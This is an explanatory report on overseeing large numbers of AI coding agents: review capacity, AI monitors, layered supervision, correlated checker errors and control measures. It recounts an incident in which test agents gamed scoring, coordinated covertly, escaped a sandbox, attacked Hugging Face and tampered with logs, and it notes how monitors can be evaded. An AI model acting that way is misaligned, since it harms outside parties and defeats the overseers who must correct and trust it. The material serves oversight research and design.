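By these figures, roughly nine times as many pull requests received no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by having work bypass its human reviewers, who did not get faster.

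The company therefore increased its output far beyond what its people could read, without an early rise in visible faults. The automatic reviews may have caught most of what people used to catch. Human review may also have been adding less than everyone thought, since reviewers were already approving about half of all pull requests without comment before the change. Either explanation would support using human review more selectively.

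The measures of quality are weak, though. Reversals and quick fixes don't capture code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, and some faults may take longer to find because fewer people read the code. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no spending limits on AI tools and many new code repositories. Developers chose when to start using AI, so its exact effect on output is uncertain. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they put the gain at 1.46 times, less than the doubling in the raw figures.

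Studies disagree about whether AI-written changes take longer to review. At this company, they took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were accepted faster than people's on average. This may be partly because the agents had easier tasks, which is the study's explanation for why one agent, Codex, was the fastest.

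Evidence from other organisations also suggests that people are reading less of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined leading open-source AI projects and found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line as output grew, and far fewer still for accounts that ran fleets of agents. The paper also cites Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. He says that people at Anthropic now step in only for exceptions, and that the company is moving towards having Claude start most of the agents. The drone operators also supervised by exception, and they still lost a third of their predicted capacity because they failed to notice problems.

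### Ways to stay within one person's capacity

The simplest response is to slow production to the rate of review. If the engineer reviews seven changes an hour, each of the twelve agents can submit one about every 103 minutes. The controller can enforce this by refusing to start new work while more than a few changes are waiting. This makes sense when a person must read everything, because an unread change goes out of date as other changes alter the code around it. It makes much less sense when most changes are harmless. Reading an ordinary change that the filter has not flagged takes far more effort than it saves, so slowing all the work to allow for it would waste most of the agents' capacity. The limit should apply only to changes that a person needs to review.

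A company can also cap the number of agents per person. A cap is easy to enforce, and it protects people from losing track of their agents, which they may not notice. But twelve agents converting old files for hours may need less attention than two agents that keep asking design questions. Danjou finds the same in his own work and sometimes runs a single agent when he needs to think. Capping the number of decisions waiting for a person would match their workload more closely than capping the number of agents.

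Grouping decisions by agent also saves time. Suppose the engineer needs 2 minutes to recall the background each time he turns to a different agent. He reads 7.5 changes an hour if he switches agents after every change, and 9 if he reads three changes from the same agent together. But an agent may build its second and third changes on a mistake in the first before he reads any of them.

Reviewing outcomes instead of actions could save the most attention. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. An engineer would check a test once and could then use it on hundreds of changes. The argument is strong when good tests fully specify the work and someone can undo it. Mitchell and colleagues object that outputs alone don't reveal every error, and that an agent may already have deleted files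 or leaked data by the time there is an output to review. The software still has to block such actions before they happen. It also has to prevent the agent from changing the tests in order to pass them.

#### Redesigning the work for the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that all of this treats the person as a fixed part, when supervising agents makes people worse at it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which observed that operators of automatic systems lose practice and so are least prepared when the automation fails. Their proposals include:

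- asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- collecting related actions so that people can judge them together
- planting known errors, and giving the reviewer a break or more training after a miss
- limiting the length of shifts and rotating people between tasks
- having people regularly do the work without AI
- making sure that reviewers do not benefit from approving the work.

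They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because users seldom study explanations and explanations can be wrong. The interviews support this doubt, since the developers had access to the agents' reasoning and mostly ignored it. The interviews also show that the developers had adapted to the agents, but by reading less.

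The evidence that oversight itself wears down people's skills is thinner. Much of it comes from other settings, such as essay writing with AI, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test their proposals together. Several of the proposals also take up reviewers' time, which is already short. Suppose writing down an opinion first adds a minute to each review, so the engineer reads 8.6 changes an hour instead of 10. If he normally notices 80 per cent of faults, he has to notice more than 93 per cent to catch more in total. If he is tired and notices only half, 59 per cent is enough. So the slower methods are most useful where reviewers have stopped paying attention.

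Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI, much as students defend a thesis. If they couldn't, development of that piece would stop until they could. Auditing a sample takes far less time than reading everything, and people who expect an audit have a reason to keep up with their agents' work. As far as Bodkin and colleagues know, no leading AI company has yet made its development depend on such a test. An audit would also come too late to prevent an individual harmful action.

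### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union will make some of this a legal duty. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

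The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

An agent that sorts job applications would be in the high-risk group, while one that writes ordinary business software normally would not. Article 14 sets no maximum number of agents or decisions per overseer. Bodkin and colleagues note that it also does not specify how much the overseer must understand, and Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do what they require. A company that put one person in charge of twelve agents sorting applications, at the pace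 of the running example, would have to argue that reading one decision in six, or spending one minute on each decision, was effective oversight.

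## Using AI systems as supervisors, in one layer or several

A company that can't find enough people to read its agents' work can have another model read it. The company pays for this reading by the token, out of the same budget that pays for the agents. If monitoring costs 20 cents for every dollar of agents' work, a budget of 100 dollars covers about 83 dollars of work and 17 dollars of monitoring, so a company that could run twelve agents without monitoring can run ten with it.

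On the curves for Jobs A, B and C, this 17 per cent cut in production money lowers total quality by only 9 per cent, from 1.53 to 1.39, because the controller gives up the least productive dollars. The monitor is worth its price if it prevents faults that would lower total quality by more than about 0.13. The controller can treat monitoring as a fourth job and fund it until another dollar spent on checking would prevent less quality loss than the same dollar would add if spent on work.

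### What monitoring costs and covers

Constitutional Classifiers is a safety filter that screens chats for requests such as help with weapons. Anthropic cut its overhead from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the earlier overhead as a limit on the system's practical use. Press articles that report an overhead of over 20 per cent are referring to the earlier version.

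The current version saves money by sending only flagged exchanges to a larger classifier and by reusing computation, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. As a model writes text, it produces internal states called *activations*, which the software normally discards. A small program called a *probe* checks them for patterns that tend to accompany harmful requests. The probe takes almost no extra computation, so it can screen every exchange. The new version also refuses fewer harmless requests, 0.05 per cent compared with 0.38 per cent for the earlier version.

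Agents are harder to monitor with little compute, because a monitor for coding agents has to judge whether an action goes beyond what the user asked for, whereas the classifiers look for a few kinds of dangerous content in a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company stopped relying on checks of single actions because an agent that works for hours or days can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to something nobody would have approved. Its monitor therefore follows the whole run.

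Following a whole run can take far more reading. Suppose an agent's hourly log of 40,000 tokens consists of 80 actions of 500 tokens each. A monitor that reads each action once reads 40,000 tokens. If it rereads the log from the start at every action, it reads 1.62 million. Rereading only at every tenth action cuts this to 180,000, but up to nine actions can then go by before the monitor looks again. (Providers usually charge less for text that a model has just read, so the cost rises less steeply than the token count.)

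In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the models it monitored. The company then required monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all tool use by GPT-6 Astra. By the end of October, it monitored all frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations, and internal use of its coding agent Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But in August the company did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders cannot calculate how much monitoring adds to that total.

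Google DeepMind tracks coverage (the share of activity it monitors), recall (the share of bad behaviour the monitor catches) and the time until someone responds. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes these measures but gives no values. A company needs to do well on all three. For example, a company with 95 per cent coverage, 80 per cent recall and a timely response to 70 per cent of alarms would stop only 53 per cent of harmful actions.

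OpenAI has published some response times for its monitoring system. In a replay of the July attack on Hugging Face, the expanded system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (a closed test environment), more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. A replay is an easy test, because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it expanded the monitoring. In a real incident in September, the system flagged a breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert 3 minutes later. That is quick for a person but too slow for an action that nobody can undo. Shah and Flynn likewise want software to block particularly high-risk actions in advance.

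Google DeepMind has also run a prototype monitor on a million coding-agent tasks. Most of the events it flagged came from agents misunderstanding a request or being too eager to complete it, not from hostile intent. A short question to the user could often have prevented these errors.

Monitoring after the fact can also be expensive. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day using AI to search 50 petabytes of records for earlier incidents. At list prices, that would pay for one day of agent use by about 200 OpenAI researchers with median usage.

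### The arithmetic of layers

A single supervisor can't read the reports of 1,000 agents, so a company may put supervisors in layers, each reporting to the one above. The table compares two arrangements, assuming that each supervisor can read 60,000 tokens an hour and that each layer passes on 80 per cent of what matters.

| | Ten per supervisor | 32 per supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors in each layer | 100, 10 and 1 | 32 and 1 |
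| Total supervisors | 111 | 33 |
| Share of what matters that reaches the top | 51% | 64% |
| Tokens a supervisor can read per agent | 6,000 | 1,875 |

The wider arrangement has fewer layers where information can be lost, but each agent gets less than a third as much attention. If this makes supervisors miss more, the advantage shrinks. The two arrangements pass on the same amount when supervisors with 32 agents pass on about 72 per cent of the important information, since 0.72 × 0.72 is about 0.51.

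The wider arrangement has a clearer advantage when both arrangements have the same budget. If the 33 supervisors share the same total budget as the 111, each can read about 200,000 tokens an hour, or 6,300 per agent. Each agent then gets slightly more attention than in the narrow arrangement, with one fewer layer of supervision. Unlike a human manager, an AI supervisor can read three times as much when given three times the computing budget, until the reports no longer fit into its context window or it starts to overlook things in the longer text.

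#### What economists found about human hierarchies

The multiplication comes from the economist Oliver Williamson. His *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) argues that firms cannot grow without limit because each layer of management loses some of the information passing up and some of the instructions passing down. He called this *control loss*.

Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz replied in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978) that the limit depends on how supervision works. Control loss need not limit the firm's size if workers can't tell when a supervisor is checking them. If they can tell, they may work properly only during checks, and the losses build up from layer to layer. This adds to the case for unpredictable checks, at least for agents that behave differently when they detect monitoring. Shah and Flynn treat the ability to recognize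 monitoring as one way future agents could evade detection.

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) gives layers a different purpose. Workers solve the common problems and pass up only the ones they can't solve, so those above them can specialise in rare problems. Suppose each coding agent submits 5 changes an hour and passes up one in ten, and a supervisor spends 6 minutes on each change it receives. Each agent then needs 3 minutes of supervision an hour, so one supervisor can serve 20 agents, compared with two if it read every change. The saving depends on agents recognising what they can't do, and current agents tend to overrate their own work.

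*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) similarly reserves human effort for decisions, which are rare, and leaves routine changes to mechanical checks. It also requires the amount of oversight per change to fall as the number of changes grows. A flat overhead of 20 per cent doesn't meet that condition, because ten times as much work needs ten times as much monitoring.

In OpenAI's layered system, probes look for suspicious activity, reviewer models examine the agent's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript before deciding whether a person needs to step in. Unlike managers in a chain, the upper layers see original records instead of summaries written by the layers below, so an early layer can't misdescribe a problem to the layer above, although it can still miss one.

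### Changing the rewards or the size of the team

*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) uses economic theory to work out how large a team should be and how to reward its members. Each agent chooses how much effort to make and, other things being equal, prefers to make less. The team's designer sees only a noisy measure of total output, and the noise grows faster than the team. Agents dislike uncertain rewards, so noise makes strong rewards expensive for the designer.

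For identical agents, the best reward per unit of measured output is

*b* = *q* / (1 + *rcG*(*n*)σ²)

where *q* is the price of the output, *r* is the agents' dislike of risk, *c* sets the cost of effort, σ² is the basic level of noise, and *G*(*n*) describes how noise grows with the number of agents, *n*.

Suppose noise grows with the square of the team's size, and the best team has ten agents. The best reward is then *q*/2. If σ² quadruples and the designer keeps all ten agents, the reward has to fall to *q*/5. Ray shows that the designer does better by cutting the team to five agents, which returns the best reward to *q*/2. The designer therefore responds to changes in σ² by adjusting the team's size and keeping the reward the same.

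The reward stays exactly the same only if the agents are identical and noise grows as a power of team size. For other kinds of noise Ray considers, adjusting the team reduces the change in reward but doesn't eliminate it.

Ray then adds an AI supervisor that can spend resources to make the measure more accurate. When noise rises, the agents' reward still doesn't change, but the supervisor's bonus falls, because the designer shrinks the team and a smaller team needs less supervision. One might expect the bonus to rise instead, since output is harder to measure.

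#### Who should supervise the best agents

Ray also concludes that the best supervisors should oversee the best agents. If noise again grows with the square of team size, then under his profit formula, halving the agents' cost of effort multiplies profit by eight, while halving the supervisor's cost doubles it. With two teams and two supervisors, if one team's agents have half the cost of the other's and one supervisor has half the cost of the other, pairing the better supervisor with the better agents yields 70 per cent more total profit than the opposite pairing.

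The conclusion can reverse when a supervisor's job is to catch faults. Suppose 2 per cent of the stronger agents' changes are bad and 10 per cent of the weaker agents' are. The better supervisor catches 90 per cent of bad changes and the other catches 60 per cent. If each team makes 100 changes, Ray's pairing of the better supervisor with the stronger agents catches 7.8 bad changes on average, and the opposite pairing catches 10.2. The better supervisor should go to the stronger agents only if their faults are harder to find or do enough extra damage.

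#### Whether agents respond to rewards

The theory requires agents that weigh rewards against effort and risk, and Ray tests it with numerical simulations, not real AI agents. He says his agents are closer to those in reinforcement learning than to a plain language model. Rewards during training do change behaviour. For example, Liu and colleagues' controller learned to spend less when it was rewarded for low cost. But training normally ends before an agent starts work. After that, a promised bonus is only text in the agent's instructions, and it may or may not affect what the agent does.

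The designer also doesn't have to guess how hard a language-model agent is working, because the controller sets its token budget and can count every token it uses. But the controller can't directly see whether the work is correct. The unreliable cooperation found in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* also differs from how an economic actor pursuing a shared goal would behave.

The advice about team size depends on the same assumption. In Ray's formula, the best team size grows without limit as *r*, the dislike of risk, approaches zero. A company may still want a smaller team when output is hard to judge, but being unable to check a larger one is a better reason than dislike of risk.

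### A weaker model watching a stronger one

A supervisor that costs less than the agents it watches is usually also less capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how much this matters. They rated models with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a player 400 points ahead of an opponent has ten-to-one odds of winning. Each model had a general score from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and separate scores for how well it played the attacker and the overseer in four games:

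- Mafia: five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them through discussion and votes.
- Debate: the two debaters count as attackers, and the judge is the overseer.
- Backdoor Code: an attacker hides a harmful change in a program, and an overseer tries to spot it.
- Wargames: one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third decides what happens.

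| Game | Overseer's estimated success against an attacker 400 points stronger | Role that gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Attacker |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Overseer |

Debate looks best, but a judge could be right half the time by guessing. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers were more likely to produce a working backdoor but no better at hiding one. Even the strongest attackers won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10 per cent estimate seems to depend heavily on extending the fitted trend beyond the games played.

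#### Climbing in steps

The estimates already allow for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which, once trusted, oversees a still stronger one. Each step is easier than a single large jump, but every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step.

Whether steps help depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable. The table shows the chance of success when the final attacker's general ability is 800 points above the first overseer's, and general ability helps both roles equally.

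| Steps | Overseer has a 600-point advantage in the game | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 65% | 0.03% |

When the overseer has this advantage, using four steps nearly triples the chance of success, but each added step is also another point where oversight can fail. In an even game, extra steps only lower the chance of success. Engels and colleagues show that when the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches 0.0058 times the gap in general ability, which is between four and five steps for a gap of 800 points.

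In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rose as the gap widened. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a range of gaps, and one was best when the attacker was much stronger. A company should therefore measure which side has the advantage on its own kind of work before adding steps.

Engels and colleagues calculated the results of the multi-step games from single steps instead of playing them, and they warn that real steps may depend on one another, for instance if a model that evaded its overseer then oversees the next. They also had to instruct the models to deceive, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Unlike these overseers, a company's monitor can check an agent many times and may be able to read the agent's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading an agent's reasoning catches more misbehaviour than reading its actions alone, and that most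 models were fairly easy to monitor this way, though not perfectly.

### Checkers that miss the same things

The main objection to adding AI supervisors is that they may share blind spots, in which case a second checker adds little. Two checkers that each miss a share *m* of faults jointly miss

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 20 per cent of faults, they jointly miss 4 per cent when their mistakes are independent, 12 per cent with a correlation of 0.5, and 20 per cent when their mistakes are identical.

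Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using a second checker from another company therefore reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them.

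Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, AI supervisors will become less useful as a second opinion as companies rely on them more.

These results don't directly give the correlation in the formula. Two models that choose the same wrong answer on a test can still find different faults in a program. Checkers can also use different methods. Anthropic found that its probe, which reads a model's activations, and its classifier, which reads the text, each caught things the other missed, so the final system uses both. The announcement doesn't report how much their misses overlap, and both look for dangerous content in chats, not faults in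 agents' work.

Two monitors can also miss the same problem because they read the same activity log. If an agent has altered that log, adding a second monitor that reads it does not help, even if the second monitor is designed differently. Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that about one in five of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack had tried to tamper with their own activity logs.

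If all 111 supervisors run on the same model, they share blind spots. A supervisor is then more likely to pass on what the one below it passed on, so more than 51 per cent of the information may reach the top. But the missing information will always be of the same kind, and no supervisor at any level will report it.

A company can measure the overlap by planting 100 known faults and counting how many both checkers miss. If each misses 20 and both miss the same 12, the second checker catches 8 faults that the first missed. An independent checker that missed half of all faults would catch 10 of those 20, so a much weaker checker can be the better choice if it misses different faults. The engineer could be that checker, since he probably makes different mistakes from a model, but he should test this with the same planted faults.

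## Overseeing what agents do as a group

An engineer who checks the twelve agents' changes one at a time can approve two changes that are harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose one agent adds a page that lists customer records, which is safe because only logged-in staff can open it. Another agent, fixing an unrelated bug, removes the login check from that part of the program. A careful reviewer could accept either change on its own, but together they let people who aren't logged in see the records.

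Random checks find such pairs much less often than they find single faults. An engineer who reads 10 of the hour's 60 changes has a 17 per cent chance of reading any particular change, but a 2.5 per cent chance (10/60 × 9/59) of reading both changes in a particular pair. If he does read both, he still has to notice the connection between them.

The number of pairs of agents that could affect one another grows much faster than the number of agents. A group of *N* agents has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 12 agents form 66 pairs and 1,200 agents form 719,400. With a hundred times as many agents, there are almost 11,000 times as many pairs.

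These are upper limits, because most pairs never interact. An overseer can therefore concentrate on the channels through which agents interact, such as shared files and messages. But the overseer has to know what those channels are, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents interacted through one that nobody had planned for.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. The models ran with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they could reach the same internal store of software packages, and some began leaving messages for one another there.

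The best count of what followed comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat.

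Some of this behaviour made sense only in the context of the group. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others information. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left. An overseer who checked only the result of one of these agents would have seen an ordinary failed run. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

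A person watching the board from the start could not have kept up. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. Someone reading one message a minute would have read only 180 of them.

Nobody was watching this research run. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but they mainly covered internal coding work, not runs like this one. OpenAI also had security software that looked for suspicious activity on its network, and both the software and OpenAI's staff picked up several signals.

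| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Responders found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
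| 4–5 July | Agents' traffic put the package store out of service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the store, rebuilt it, and let testing resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

None of these signals came from the attack on Hugging Face, which took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July, nine days after they entered Hugging Face's systems.

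Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. That seems fair. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. People had seen the message board twice before the attack, but they handled each alert as a separate problem.

The incident is weaker evidence against checking agents one at a time than it first appears. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so a monitor reading even one agent's reasoning could have raised the alarm. OpenAI says its automatic reviewer, which it had not used in these tests, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tried afterwards. (METR did not check OpenAI's claims about its safeguards.) But one agent's record would not have shown how many others were involved, which responders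 needed to know when they decided in June to let the test continue.

### Reading the record afterwards

One person spending a minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files would need 29 working weeks to get through them. The agents' transcripts are far longer, often millions of tokens each. A transcript of 2 million tokens would take about 100 hours to read at 240 words a minute, and METR had about 1,300 transcripts.

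Three researchers, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which used about $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI supplied the computing for free and could remove confidential material from the published report.

These agents often made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary, for example, did not make clear that an attacking agent was being deceptive when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The summaries ran to well over a thousand pages, so the researchers could check only some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol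 had itself run about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and METR could not rule out that it misled the investigators on purpose.

METR believes that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. The investigation was still narrow, and according to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

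The record was also incomplete. METR found clear signs that at least 20 per cent of the agents were interested in tampering with transcripts, and it found actual tampering in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the tampering it found were small, obvious tests, though more skilful tampering would have been harder to find.

OpenAI's own investigation was much larger. By early August, the company had used AI to scan more than 7 billion logs, which took 3 million hours of computing on AI chips. Three infrastructure experts told Fortune (2026) that this computing time was worth between 4 and 15 million dollars.

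OpenAI has since begun a wider review of old records, which it says costs more than 500,000 dollars a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) and elbalad.news' *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها* both rely on the same Guardian article, so they do not independently confirm the figure. A Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, puts the records at roughly 50 petabytes and says the work will take months, but does not mention the daily cost.

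If the review takes three months at that rate, it will cost about 45 million dollars, or 90 cents per gigabyte. A gigabyte of text is around 250 million tokens, and reading that much with a capable model would cost far more than 90 cents. Ordinary software or very small models must therefore be discarding most of the records first, and the review can miss whatever they discard.

Searching old records also finds problems late. In June, agents accessed non-public data on a New South Wales government website, but OpenAI did not discover this until 29 September.

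Better logs would have made the transcripts easier to read. They did not give the time of each action, and OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing to reconstruct the timestamps, so METR had to estimate them. Recording the time and the agent's identity as each action happens takes almost no effort.

### Limiting what agents send each other

Limiting how much agents communicate with each other can make oversight easier, because errors spread more slowly and the overseer has less to read, but limiting how much they communicate with the overseer can hide problems.

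A company can set the limit according to how much the overseer has time to read. If each of the twelve agents may send five notes an hour of up to 50 words each, the engineer has at most 3,000 words to read, which takes about 13 minutes. With 1,200 agents, the same limit allows 300,000 words an hour, which would take 21 hours to read. The company could then divide the agents into 100 groups of twelve that cannot contact one another. This cuts the number of pairs of agents that can contact each other from 719,400 to 6,600, though the notes still add up to more than one person can read.

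Limiting communication between agents may reduce quality only slightly when a controller already coordinates the work. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, groups whose subordinates could also message one another directly took many more turns and solved no more tasks. Limits do more harm when each agent has evidence that the others need, because agents already share too little in that situation. Separate groups may also repeat each other's work.

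The Hugging Face record gives some idea of what a cap on volume would have done. About 87 per cent of the entries on the board were pieces of files, and the average file took up almost 190 entries. The agents sent about 50 ordinary messages each over five days. A cap of 20 entries a day per agent would have allowed most of those messages, but an agent would have needed more than nine days to post an average file. The cap would therefore have slowed the sharing of tools much more than the sharing of ideas, unless agents had divided the files among themselves.

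Agents that are copies of the same model can share ideas in very short messages. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because they had the same training and similar tasks. The agents also invented some of the same conventions independently. Limiting messages cannot prevent copies from each making the same mistake on their own.

### One logged channel

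A company can give agents an approved channel, record everything on it and block other channels. The main advantage is that the overseer knows where to look. The July message board happened to give investigators the same advantage, since OpenAI estimates that it carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages in the package store.

The software that carries the messages should add the sender's name and the time. On the July board, any agent could post under any name, and one impersonated another by mistake. At least 19 agents then published keys for signing their messages, but another agent accepted a signature without checking it.

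Logging a channel doesn't have to reduce the quality of the work, since agents can still send what they need, but storing and reading the messages takes resources. A greater risk is that a channel open to every agent spreads bad ideas quickly. After one agent showed that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within a day. It is safer to deliver each message only to the agents that need it and let the overseer read all the messages.

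Agents that have an approved channel may also use others. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this training led them to improvise their own channels. The company now plans to train models to be more wary of messages from unverified sources, but it has not published results.

### Counting across the whole fleet

Some patterns appear only in totals. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 per cent chance per hour of being refused access for an innocent reason, such as a mistyped address. The overseer should expect about 12 refusals an hour. If 30 agents begin testing the limits of their access and each is refused once in the same hour, no agent looks unusual on its own, but the total rises to about 42.

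An alarm set at 25 refusals would catch this every time. If innocent refusals are independent, it would raise a false alarm only about once in two months. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent, because innocent refusals often come together when a broken service refuses every agent at once. The software could count refusals separately for each service to make such breakdowns easier to recognise.

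Counting does not interfere with the agents' work, so it takes only some computing and the time people spend on false alarms. The evidence from July is encouraging, although it comes from hindsight. Apart from the messages, the part of the package store that held the board contained about 18.8 million files and directories. METR's first impression was that fewer than 5 per cent of them came from ordinary use, so even a rough count of unusual entries should have stood out. On 4 July, the total traffic brought down the service, and the outage acted as a crude alarm of this kind by leading responders to the compromise.

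A controller could also track spending and flag any task on which many agents have used far more than the usual budget without success. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there had never been solved by any model. Stopping work on a flagged task saves money and removes a reason to cheat, but it risks giving up on a few tasks that are hard yet possible.

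OpenAI says it is adding alarms for unusual volumes of network traffic and rules for escalating cases of unauthorised coordination between agents. It has not reported how often these alarms are right.

### Stopping every agent at once

Stopping agents one by one is too slow when an alarm suggests that many are involved. OpenAI is building tools to halt all runs of a given type, model or task. It expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

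When a false alarm stops the twelve agents for half an hour, they lose six hours of work in total. If this happened once a day to agents running around the clock, they would lose about 2 per cent of their time. The damage is greater if the stop interrupts a step that has to finish, such as moving a database, so agents should save a working version before each one.

An unplanned event in July gives some evidence of what stopping only some of the agents achieves. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, for reasons that METR could not determine. By early that morning, all eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack were gone. Activity on the board fell sharply, but the remaining agents kept copying data and collecting passwords until Hugging Face shut them out the next day.

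Stopping the agents is also not enough if their work remains. OpenAI erased the old messages when it rebuilt the package store on 6 July, but by 8 July new agents had started another board. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that the July attackers had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. A halt therefore has to include the places where agents can leave material for later agents, and someone has to inspect and clear those places before work resumes.
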